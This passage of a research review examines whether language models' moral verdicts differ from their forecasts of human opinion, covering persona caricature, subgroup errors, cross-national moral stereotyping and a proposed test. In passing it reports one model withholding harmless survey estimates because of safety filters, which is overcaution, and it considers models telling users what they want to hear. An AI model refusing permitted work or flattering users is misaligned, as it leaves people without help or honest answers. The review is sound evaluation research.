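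Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) introduced this use of the word "caricature" in *CoMPosT* and measured it in free-text answers. They trained a classifier to tell a persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". If the classifier could not, they concluded that there was no caricature. They then scored the persona's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they resemble the unspecified person's answers on the same topic and 1 means they resemble what the persona writes when given no topic. When GPT-4 was asked about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity. Its simulations were especially prone to caricature when they portrayed political or marginalized groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

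This method compares a model only with itself. If members of a group did bring up their identity more than other people do, an accurate simulation would still score as a caricature. Finding forecast error requires comparing the model's answers with answers from members of the group.

### Members' own answers and outsiders' imitations

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, so the study has both a human benchmark and human forecasts.

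Four models were told to "Speak from the perspective of" someone with a given identity, and gave 100 answers to each question. One question was what it is like to have that identity in America. Two others were about the political topics on which the identities differed most, chosen from a list that included abortion, immigration and gun regulation. Others called for more constrained judgments, such as whether a message was offensive.

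The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test whether each model's answers were closer to group members' answers or to outsiders' imitations of them. The question about life in America gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models were closer to the outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The judgments of offensiveness showed no such pattern. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, it explained its view of immigration by saying that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

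These counts show how consistently the models resembled outsiders, but they don't measure how much the models differed from members. Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the training text, which rarely states who wrote it. A phrase such as "the Asian person" is more likely to appear in writing about Asian people than in writing by them, so naming the identity in a prompt leads the model to produce what others say about the group.

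The models' answers also varied less within each group than people's did, by nearly every measure of diversity. In 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible answer categories. Part of the difference between models and people may come from how the answers were categorized, because people sorted their own answers while GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

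- **Names instead of labels.** Prompts that used a name such as Darnell Pierre, rather than "Black man", usually brought the answers closer to those of Black men and women, with exceptions for some models. Names helped less for White men and women.
- **Higher temperature.** Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4 made its answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's. Only a count of unique word sequences reached the human level, and gibberish accounted for that.
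- **Personas without demographics.** Short invented biographies, personality types and even star signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as race or gender did. The researchers did not compare these answers with people's, so the extra range may not match any real population.

The models date from the summer of 2023. Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same faults as long as developers train them to predict likely text, and more recent studies partly support this prediction.

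### Distances between groups

Grief-Albert and colleagues used base and post-trained models to simulate how six groups would answer economic survey questions: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. For each of the 15 pairs of groups, they compared the total variation distance between the two groups' simulated answers with the distance between their real ones. A ratio of 1 in the table means that the simulated groups were as far apart as the real groups. The rank correlation shows how closely the model's ordering of the pairs, from most alike to most different, matched the real ordering.

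| Model | Ratio, base | Ratio, post-trained | Rank correlation, base | Rank correlation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.69 | 2.24 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.66 | 2.01 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.70 | 2.06 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The post-trained models roughly doubled the distances between groups, and the base models shrank them to about 70% of their actual size. The post-trained models were also worse at judging which groups differ most, so halving all their distances would not fully correct the errors.

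Sampling noise cannot explain the contrast. Noise makes simulated groups look further apart than they are, since even two sets of 100 answers drawn from the same evenly spread distribution would differ by about 0.10 on average. This effect is largest when answers are varied, and the base models gave the more varied answers, so their real compression is probably stronger than the 70% figure indicates.

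All these distances come from role-play. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not report the same ratio for direct estimates. A model that exaggerates when it plays a Republican may exaggerate less when it estimates what percentage of Republicans agree.

In Pew Research Center's simulated panel, described earlier, errors were larger for particular groups than for the public. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and gives these average errors:

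| Group | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Democrats | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Republicans | 16.1 |

Smaller groups have noisier benchmarks, which raises their measured error, but not by enough to matter here. A group making up a tenth of the smallest Pew sample would have about 340 members. By the sampling error formula given earlier, its benchmark would be off by about 2 points on average for an evenly split question. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so noise of that size would raise an error of 12.4 points only to about 12.6.

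The party figures also indicate how much of the error was caricature. If the model had always pushed the two parties equally far in opposite directions, the errors would have nearly cancelled in the figure for all adults, since about half the public supports each party. The two parties' errors average close to 15 points and the error for all adults is 12.4, so only a little cancelled. Most of the error either moved both parties the same way or fell mainly on one of them.

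A model's tendency to give the most likely answer, discussed in the previous section, can produce both patterns. Suppose the model gives every member of a group that group's most common answer. If 40% of one group and 60% of another approve, it forecasts 0% and 100%, so a 20-point difference becomes a 100-point difference. If 60% and 90% approve, it forecasts 100% for both, and the 30-point difference disappears. This exaggerates differences when the groups' majorities disagree and erases them when the majorities agree. On trade with China, 98% of all simulated respondents gave one answer, so two equal halves of the simulated public could have differed by at most 4 points.

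Other tests of simulated respondents found similar weaknesses. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that they predicted subgroups' answers poorly, although people often cite subgroup analysis as an advantage of the method. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which forecasts for the whole public came within 4 points on familiar political questions, while errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight is a polling firm with a commercial interest in the result. Some of its largest errors may be noise, because results from a group of 20 people can be expected to miss by about 9 points by chance.

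### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), is the largest test of group forecasts on moral values. It used answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who had rated statements from 1 to 5. The statements covered six kinds of moral concern: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

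As Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, describes the method, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements, ten times per question. These answers are forecasts. For each country the team combined the forecast errors into one overall distance,

d = √[(f₁ − t₁)² + … + (f₆ − t₆)²],

where f and t are the forecast and the human average for each of the six concerns.

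The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Overall, their estimates were furthest off in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Dolan reports that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations, and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernized ones. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says the models portray less Westernized nations as less morally concerned than they are.

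The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West when prompted in local languages, so English prompts do not explain the result. For this comparison, the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in the same languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. A second questionnaire, based on a theory that divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, gave the same pattern across 63 countries. The main survey took place online, so its participants may be better educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries. If that made them more like Westerners, the true errors for their countries could be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

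This is stereotyping, but it may not be caricature in the sense defined above. Errors that raise Western scores and lower non-Western ones widen the difference only if Western scores were already higher. If the real averages were 3.4 for a Western country and 3.8 for a non-Western one, a forecast 0.2 too high for the first and 0.2 too low for the second would put both at 3.6, erasing the difference. Slightly larger errors would reverse it. Because the models forecast only averages, the study cannot show whether they also understated disagreement within countries.

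*EvalMORAAL* (2025) also found that models agree more closely with opinion in Western regions, after comparing 20 models with moral questions from two international surveys covering 55 and 39 countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) had a model make moral evaluations in several languages, and these were closest to opinion in Western, rich and democratic countries. However, this second study concerns the model's own verdicts, because changing the language of a prompt does not ask for a forecast.

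In the test of family values by Dillion and colleagues, Llama's forecasts were most accurate for India and South Africa, so forecasts are not always more accurate for Western countries. That test used newer models than the three GPT models in the study of 48 countries, and its questions were about family roles rather than broad moral concerns. Either difference could explain the better result.

### Liberals and conservatives

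Atari told Dolan that the 48-country study grew out of the known tendency of liberals and conservatives to misjudge each other's moral values in predictable ways. The classic evidence is *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), in which Graham, Nosek and Haidt gave 2,212 American visitors to a research website a questionnaire on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Participants answered some parts as themselves, some as "a typical liberal" and some as "a typical conservative", all on six-point scales.

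People correctly predicted that liberals would care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity, but they exaggerated the differences. Graham and colleagues report an average predicted difference of 1.41 points and a real one of 0.57. The differences they list for each scale average 1.34 predicted and 0.68 real, so people overestimated by a factor of about two to two and a half. The difference they predicted between typical liberals and conservatives was even larger than the real difference between participants at the two political extremes, which averaged about 1 point.

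Liberals and conservatives both exaggerated how extreme their own side's moral concerns were, as well as their opponents'. Liberals exaggerated most. The real difference between the two groups in how much harm matters to moral decisions was 0.57 points. Liberals predicted 1.78, while conservatives predicted 0.58. For how much authority matters, the real difference was 0.43, and conservatives predicted 1.11.

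A model that learned about conservatives partly from what liberals write about them could acquire the same stereotype, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that models resemble outsiders. However, most of the evidence on models and partisans comes from political questions. The twofold exaggeration by post-trained models is close to the human figure, but we can't tell from these numbers whether models or people exaggerate more, because the model figure measures distances between whole distributions of answers to economic questions, while the human figure is based on average moral ratings.

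The human data do show how a stereotype can create a gap between someone's own verdict and their forecast of other people's. When people rated the importance of harm as they thought a typical conservative would, their average was 2.46, but conservatives' own average was 3.43. Someone whose own rating was 3.43 and who shared the stereotype would seem to care about harm almost a point more than conservatives do, even though their rating would match the conservative average.

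### When caricature distorts a national forecast

A forecast for a population is the average of the forecasts for its groups, weighted by group size, and its error is the average of their errors, weighted the same way. The effect of caricature on the national forecast therefore depends on how large the groups are. The table shows groups A and B again, where 40% and 60% approve and the model forecasts 20% and 80%.

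| Share of population in A | Share in B | True approval | Forecast approval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 54% | 62% | +8 |
| 10% | 90% | 58% | 74% | +16 |

If the two groups are the same size, the errors of −20 and +20 points cancel. If they make up 30% and 70% of the population, the forecast is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62%, while true approval is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54%. The model overstates the national majority because the larger group's error has more weight.

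More generally, suppose a model places every group k times as far from some fixed point c as it really is. If true approval in the population is T, then

error in the population forecast = (k − 1)(T − c).

In the table, k is 3 and c is 50%, so the error in the national forecast is twice the distance between true national approval and 50%. If the model instead exaggerates each group's distance from the national average, c equals T and the error is zero. The national forecast can then be perfect, whatever the sizes of the groups, even though every group forecast is wrong.

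A model can also exaggerate the views of only one group. Pew Research Center found that 72% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats approved of Donald Trump's performance in January 2026, counting people who lean towards each party. The simulated figures were 88% and 7%. The model widened the difference between the parties from 66 points to 81, almost entirely by overstating Republican approval, and no opposite error among Democrats cancelled this out. National approval of 37% implies that Republicans made up about 47% of the two groups together. The expected national error is then 0.47 × 16 + 0.53 × 1, or about 8 points, which is nearly all of the 9-point error Pew observed.

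### Gaps measured against one group

Errors that cancel out in a national forecast remain in full when a researcher compares a model's verdict with its forecast for a single group. Suppose the model's own verdict on the act is 70, and groups A and B are the same size.

| Compared with | Verdict v | Forecast f | Benchmark t | Verdict gap v − f | True difference v − t | Forecast error f − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
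| Whole population | 70 | 50 | 50 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Group A | 70 | 20 | 40 | +50 | +30 | −20 |
| Group B | 70 | 80 | 60 | −10 | +10 | +20 |

The gap between the model and the whole population is correct, but the gap with group A is 20 points too large and the gap with group B has the wrong sign. As a result, the model's approval seems to fall between that of the two groups, when it is higher than both.

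Comparing the two gaps with each other makes matters worse. Since

(v − f_A) − (v − f_B) = f_B − f_A,

the model's verdict drops out. The difference between the gaps, 60 points here, is simply the difference the model expects between the groups, and it would be 60 whatever the model's own view was. A researcher who found that a model's verdicts exceed the expected views of conservatives by much more than those of liberals would have learned how far apart the model places the two sides.

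## If a model's verdict and its forecast differ, is the verdict its own?

A bad forecast can change the size of a verdict gap or reverse its sign, but it doesn't explain why a model gives two different answers. The model may have reached its verdict without using its forecast. Few studies have asked the same model for both a verdict and a forecast, and the largest allows a rough count of how often the forecast was at fault.

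### How often the two answers differ

In the commonsense study by Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, 35 models gave the same answer to both questions for about 90% of the 4,407 statements. The researchers asked the questions in separate chats so that neither answer could influence the other.

A forecast counted as correct if it named the side that at least half of the human participants took. Accuracy ranged from 33.9% for the smallest model, a version of Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters, to 84.0% for Mixtral-8x22B. GPT-5's forecasts were correct for 79.6% of statements, and its own verdicts matched the majority on 71.9%.

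Since both answers are yes or no, exactly one of them matches the majority whenever they differ. Let x be the share of statements on which only the forecast matches, and y the share on which only the verdict does. Then

x + y = share of statements on which the two answers differ,

x − y = accuracy of the forecasts − agreement of the verdicts with the majority.

Averaged over the 35 models, the forecasts were correct for 72.8% of statements and the verdicts matched the majority on 71.3%. Exactly one of the two matched the majority on about 10% of statements. The study does not report how these cases divide, but its scores imply that only the forecast matched on roughly 6% of statements and only the verdict on roughly 4%.

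| | Forecast matches the majority | Forecast does not |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict matches the majority | 67% | 4% |
| Verdict does not | 6% | 23% |

The forecast was wrong in about four out of ten disagreements, and in those cases the verdict matched the majority opinion. For example, GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a probability of 95% when asked whether it agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", but only 40% when asked whether most people would agree. Of the 22 participants who rated the statement, 19 agreed with it. Comparing only the model's verdict and forecast would have suggested that its opinion was unusual.

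GPT-5 did better than the average model. Its forecasts were correct 7.7 percentage points more often than its verdicts matched the majority, so when the two differed, the forecast must have been right more than half the time. If they differed on 10% of statements, as the average model's did, the forecast was right in nearly nine in ten of those cases.

These counts are approximate. Each statement had about 23 participants, so chance alone could decide which side had the majority on a divisive statement. The prompt also didn't define "most people", and the participants were nearly all Americans, 58% of them liberal on social questions. A correct forecast of national opinion could therefore count as a mistake.

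Participants classed 3,191 of the statements as "normative", but few of these are clearly moral, because the category covers any judgment, belief, value or convention. It includes the advice to wear business clothes to the office, for example. Of the 25 statements on which the most models gave two different answers, 15 are aphorisms, such as "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way". The list also includes some moral and political questions. Fourteen of the 35 models gave two different answers about supporting abortion rights, and 14 did so about offering illegal immigrants a path to citizenship.

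### The same wrong answer twice

A strong objection to blaming the forecast for a gap is that an inaccurate forecast alone doesn't create one. Suppose a model has a single estimate of what people think, g, and gives it in answer to both questions. Its verdict v and forecast f both equal g, so v − f = 0 however inaccurate g is. If the two answers differ, the verdict must come from something other than the forecast.

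In case A in the first section, forecast error explains the whole gap, but the model cannot have reached its verdict of 70 by repeating its forecast of 90.

The objection is correct about that, but "its own" can mean two things. A verdict is independent if the model did not derive it from its forecast, and distinctive if it differs from what people think. The verdict in case A is independent of the stated forecast but not distinctive. An error in the forecast can make an ordinary verdict look distinctive, but a verdict copied from that forecast would still match it and so wouldn't look independent.

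We can infer from a gap that the verdict is independent of the forecast only if the two answers are on the same scale. If a model always sides with the majority it expects and forecasts 70% approval, it will approve every time. Then v is 100, f is 70, and the gap is 30 points, although the verdict depends entirely on the forecast. The commonsense study avoids this problem because it asked only which side most people would take, so a model that followed the expected majority would have given the same answer to both questions.

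The two questions are worded differently, so the gap between their answers must also be larger than the differences that wording alone produces. In one case described earlier, reversing the order of two options changed a model's stated politics from conservative to liberal in nearly every attempt.

### Two estimates of opinion in one model

The objection also assumes that a model has only one estimate of human opinion, when it may have several that conflict. Liu and colleagues found that two ways of getting a forecast for the same country disagreed about the most common answer on 37% of questions. Jang and colleagues found that post-trained models can describe a distribution of answers that they cannot reproduce when they answer one question at a time. The knowledge a model uses to state a percentage therefore need not affect its ordinary answers.

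Training on human ratings could create such a conflict. When raters reward the answers they approve of, the model's verdicts move towards the raters' opinions. Developers have less reason to check the model's forecasts against surveys, so the forecasts may still reflect what the training text suggests about public opinion. The verdict then works as an unstated forecast of what raters will approve, and the gap is between that forecast and the stated one about public opinion.

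| | Raters who approve | Verdict v | Forecast f | Benchmark t | Verdict gap v − f | True difference v − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters resemble the public | 70 | 70 | 90 | 70 | −20 | 0 |
| Raters differ from the public | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 | +20 | +20 |

The two rows have the same numbers as cases A and B in the first section. The verdict in the second row is distinctive, but it may still be only a prediction of what a particular group of raters wants.

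The same doubt remains when models really do differ from people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) subtracted people's average ratings of short moral scenarios from models' ratings. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. This pattern is typical of liberals, and it could come from liberal raters who scored the models' answers during training, from the training text, or from some reasoning by the models that favours liberal conclusions.

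Post-training seems to affect a model's verdict and its forecast separately, although the evidence comes from forecasts of behaviour rather than opinion. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared four post-trained versions of the OLMo model, which differed in size and type of training. One version answered that reporting a crime was right in 58% of cases and that people would report it in 75%. Another gave 84% and 11%. The verdict minus the forecast was therefore −17 points for the first version and +72 for the second. Both versions answered the same dilemmas, so a change in human opinion can't explain the difference.

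Still, learning from raters' approval doesn't by itself make a model's verdict a second forecast. People also learn morals partly from the approval and disapproval of others, and we don't conclude that their verdicts are predictions. A trained verdict is a forecast only if it still depends on expected approval, so that it would change if the model learned that raters thought differently. The difference between the model's verdict and its forecast of human opinion is not evidence of that dependence.

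The idea also predicts that verdicts will follow public opinion more closely than forecasts do, at least if raters resemble the public. For GPT-5, the evidence points the other way. In the commonsense study, its forecasts were correct more often than its verdicts matched the majority. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, its forecasts also appeared closer than its verdicts to people's ratings of moral scenarios. The idea may hold for particular questions, but it does not describe GPT-5's usual behaviour.

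A verdict could instead be a guess about what the user wants to hear. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this in some GPT models by clarifying the model's role and examining its reasoning. They concluded that the models were probably answering for themselves rather than inferring the user's beliefs.

### When the verdict matches people and the forecast does not

If v is close to t but f is far from both, this suggests that something other than the stated forecast keeps the verdict close to human opinion. Ratings could do this, as the last table showed, but so could moral reasons. People condemn beating a dog for fun because it hurts the dog. A model that responds to the same fact will also condemn it, even if the model wrongly forecasts that most people don't care.

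Both explanations predict the same values of v, f and t, so measuring these more precisely cannot show which explanation is right. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models agreed with people on easy cases, but this doesn't help much either, because a model would match people on those cases whether it had learned their ratings or responded to their reasons.

Other evidence shows that models and people can reach the same verdict while interpreting the situation quite differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models and people judged the character of someone who had either disclosed information or stayed silent. In one comparison, models' average ratings across four conditions correlated with people's at .90 to .95, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds because there were only four averages to compare.

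The models broadly agreed with people about who deserved a favourable judgment, but differed more from them on the person's motives. People rated disclosure as no more prosocial (intended to help others) than silence, a difference of −0.01 points. Every model rated it as more prosocial, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. Averaged over the whole design, the models also rated competitive motives 1.07 points lower than people did. These attributed motives may not have produced the models' verdicts, so the study does not establish that the models' underlying reasons differed from people's. It does show that agreement on character is poor evidence that the reasons were the same.

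Changing a morally relevant fact is more revealing. Schröder and colleagues found that people considered it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, while models considered both unethical. If the models condemned the first act for people's reasons, their verdict should have changed when rats replaced cats. The models may have responded to the familiar wording, or they may have given more weight to the suffering of rats than people do, which would be a distinctive moral view. Neither possibility would have been apparent from the cat scenario alone, because people and models agreed on it.

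### Forecasts pulled towards the verdict

A gap can also be too small. People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. If a model's forecast moves towards its own verdict in the same way, it will hide part of any true difference. Let w be the weight that the forecast gives to the verdict, from 0 to 1, and suppose the forecast is otherwise accurate. Then

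f = (1 − w)t + wv, and therefore v − f = (1 − w)(v − t).

If the model's verdict is 90, the human benchmark is 70 and w is 0.5, the forecast is 80. The verdict truly differs from the benchmark by 20 points, but the gap between the verdict and the forecast is only 10. If w is 1, the gap disappears.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four models with stories from a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues. Each story offers two options, and participants choose one and then estimate what percentage of people would do the same. The models played 40 invented students. When the students could choose freely, they often nearly all picked the same option, so the researchers assigned the choices instead. They then compared estimates for the first option from students who had supposedly chosen it with estimates from those who had supposedly chosen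 the other. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign a release form at a supermarket or refuse | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Pay a traffic fine or contest it | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote for or against space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

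The models' average difference was about 11 points, compared with 19 for people. Changing a firm verdict from 0 to 100 changes the forecast by 100w points, so these averages correspond to a w of about 0.11 for models and 0.19 for people. At 0.11, the gap between verdict and forecast would still be 89% of the true difference. Mixtral's w for the supermarket story was about 0.4, which would reduce the gap to 60% of the true difference.

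These figures are hard to apply to a model's own verdicts because the choices were assigned. The experiment mainly shows that a forecast follows the choice described in the prompt, although Choi and colleagues report in a footnote that the effect also appeared when the students chose freely. None of the stories raises much of a moral question, either.

Arguments in the prompt had an even stronger influence. When the researchers added reasoning in favour of the option the student had not chosen, the effect in the supermarket story reversed, from 25.5 to −29.5 points for Claude and from 40.5 to −33.0 for Mixtral. If a model defends its verdict and then makes a forecast in the same chat, its defence may therefore influence the forecast. Asking GPT-4 to reason before estimating reduced its difference from 20.0 to 0.3 points in the story about space research. But in the supermarket story, asking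 it to reason and then review its reasoning raised the difference from 8.3 to 24.5.

Separate chats remove this influence, but the verdict and the forecast can still share an error. In the commonsense study, the average model's verdict went against the majority on about 29% of statements. On roughly four-fifths of those, the model also forecast that most people would agree with it. The model may have projected its verdict onto other people, copied its verdict from a bad forecast, or misunderstood the statement in a way that affected both answers.

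A model's values can also affect its forecast when it hasn't stated a verdict. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that the answers models sample shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. A model's forecast of what people do or think might likewise shift towards what they ought to do or think. If the model's own verdict reflects the same ideal, the gap between verdict and forecast will again be too small.

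### What people think and what they believe others think

A forecast of public opinion can be wrong because it correctly answers a different question. Surveys in 125 countries asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight global warming and how many others in their country they thought would. Overall, 69% were willing, but people thought only 43% were. Our World in Data notes that people underestimated the actual share in every country.

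A model could learn the lower figure from text in which people describe each other's attitudes, and its own answer could still happen to match actual opinion.

| Verdict v | Forecast f | Benchmark t | Verdict gap v − f | True difference v − t | Forecast error f − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 43 | 69 | +26 | 0 | −26 |

The model would look much more willing than the public when it is exactly as willing. If p is the average belief about other people's opinion, the forecast error splits into two parts:

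f − t = (f − p) + (p − t).

Here the first part is 0 and the second is −26. The forecast matches people's misperception exactly, so a researcher who wanted p would find no error in it.

Models can estimate p fairly well when asked. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models estimate what people in each of the 125 countries believed about others' willingness. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 points on average, Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1, GPT-4o mini by 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.0. Errors were larger in poorer countries and those with less internet access.

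The fullest prompt also gave each country's actual willingness and stressed that the researchers wanted people's beliefs about others, not the actual figure. Claude's error fell to about 5 points with this prompt, but GPT-4o mini's rose to about 13 and Gemini's to about 15. Those two models' answers were roughly halfway between actual and perceived willingness, even though the instructions clearly distinguished the two measures. They predicted that people would underestimate others by about 15 and 14 points, when the real average across countries was 28.7.

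In another test on 24 questions about American support for climate policies, Llama's estimates of perceived support were off by 3.7 points on average, Claude's by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's by 17.0. Gemini gave no estimates, which the researchers attribute to its safety filters.

Powdthavee and Geiger show that a model can estimate well what people believe about each other, and that a prompt can draw out a mixture of those beliefs and actual opinion. They did not ask the models for their own verdicts or for a forecast of actual willingness to pay, so their results don't show that models confuse actual opinion with people's beliefs about it when asked an ordinary question about public opinion. Willingness to pay is not a moral verdict, but the same confusion could arise on moral questions wherever people misjudge their neighbours' views.

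### Differing from people and forecasting a difference

Comparing a model's verdict with its forecast shows only whether the model predicts that it differs from people. Finding out whether it actually differs requires a survey of the relevant group.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compares models' ratings with human averages, so its measurements support the first conclusion. They cannot support the second because they include no forecasts. The commonsense study can address both, and its scores imply that one conclusion often holds without the other. The average model disagreed with the majority without forecasting the disagreement on 23% of statements, and it forecast a disagreement that did not exist on another 4%.

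The second conclusion can matter even when the forecast is wrong. Suppose a model gives someone moral advice and adds that most people would disagree with its verdict. That warning follows from v and f, and it may lead the person to discount the advice. If the forecast is wrong, the person has discounted a view most people share.

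## How can a distinctive verdict be told apart from a bad forecast?

Psychologists faced a similar ambiguity when they studied people who think themselves more moral than others. People typically predict that they would act more generously than their peers, which can't be true of people in general. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people who predict this are too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves. They couldn't tell from the two predictions alone, so they also recorded what people actually did.

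*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the figures for a charity flower sale, along with similar results for voting and for a laboratory game in which players can cooperate with or betray a partner. The table shows percentages, and the last three columns are calculated from the others.

| Act | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual | Self–other gap | Error about oneself | Error about others |
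|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83 | 56 | 43 | +27 | +40 | +13 |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90 | 67 | 61 | +23 | +29 | +6 |
| Cooperating in the game | 84 | 64 | 61 | +20 | +23 | +3 |

People were much more accurate about others than about themselves. In the daffodil study, the 27-point gap between their predictions for themselves and for others understates how badly they misjudged themselves, because both predictions were too high. Two further experiments by Epley and Dunning suggest this is partly because people use information about how most people behave when they predict others, but are unwilling to apply it to themselves.

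The same test works for models, but while it can show that a person's prediction of their own behaviour is false, it cannot show that a model's moral verdict is mistaken. The verdict is not an estimate of human opinion, so comparing it with a survey shows only whether it is distinctive.

The human result also doesn't imply that people generally forecast others well. Dunning notes that people do worse at judging what others privately feel. College students, for example, have reservations about heavy drinking but don't realise that their peers share them. Moore and Small (2007) describe another error that comes from what people know about others. People believe they are above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones, and the effect shrinks when they learn how others performed.

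### A test for models

The equivalent test for a model has six steps.

1. Choose the population, the wording of each question and the answer scale before looking at any results.
2. Ask for the verdict and the forecast in separate chats. The verdict prompt should not mention other people, and the forecast prompt should name the population.
3. Put the same questions, with the same answer options, to a sample of that population.
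4. For each question, compute the verdict gap, the true difference and the forecast error, keeping their signs.
5. Estimate the survey's sampling error by splitting the sample.
6. Repeat the forecast with several methods, and the verdict with several wordings.

The fifth step is to split the respondents at random into two halves, compare the halves' averages, and repeat with new random splits. If n people answered and their answers have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the halves has a standard deviation of 2s/√n. The error in the full sample's average has half that standard deviation, s/√n. For the scenarios used by Dillion and colleagues, this error was typically about 0.12 points, so a difference of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 1 point could not.

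In an invented example, people rate an act at −1.9 on a scale from −4 to 4, the model rates it at −2.9, and the sampling error is 0.12.

| Forecast method | Forecast f | Verdict gap v − f | True difference v − t | Forecast error f − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Simulated respondents | −2.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

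The verdict is distinctive because it is one point harsher than people's average. All three gaps have the right sign, but they range from 0.4 to 1.7, so a researcher using only one method could have badly misjudged how distinctive the verdict is.

Agreement between forecasting methods can't replace the survey. In the Singapore study described earlier, two methods erred in the same direction on 24 of 27 items. Disagreement is more informative, because when two forecasts for the same group differ by 20 points, at least one is wrong by 10 or more.

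### Why the largest gaps mislead

Surveys are expensive, so a researcher with a thousand questions may compute only the gaps between verdict and forecast and report the largest as the model's most distinctive verdicts. This tends to select bad forecasts. A gap of +30 can come from a verdict far above human opinion, a forecast far below it, or some of each. If forecast errors vary more than the verdicts' distances from human opinion, most of a large gap will usually be forecast error.

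Suppose that, over the whole set of questions, true differences and forecast errors are independent, follow bell curves and average zero. Then

expected true difference = gap × Var(v − t) ÷ [Var(v − t) + Var(f − t)],

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points for true differences and 15 for forecast errors, the fraction is 100 ÷ (100 + 225), or 0.31. A 30-point gap then implies a true difference of about 9 points, and forecast error accounts for the other 21.

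Nine points is only the average for such questions. The true difference varies around it with a standard deviation of √(100 × 225 ÷ 325), or 8.3 points. In about one case in seven, the model's verdict is at or below human opinion, despite the gap of +30.

A standard deviation of 15 points for forecast errors is realistic. Pew Research Center found an average error of 12 points for simulated respondents, and on a bell curve centred on zero, the average size of an error is about 0.8 standard deviations. The 10 points for true differences is only an assumption. If that figure is held fixed, a 30-point gap implies the following.

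| Standard deviation of forecast errors | Expected true difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 6 |

Better forecasts therefore make gaps much more informative. With forecast errors of 15 points, about 96 of the thousand questions would have a gap of at least 30 points in either direction. Those gaps would average 37 points, but the true differences on those questions would average only 11 or 12.

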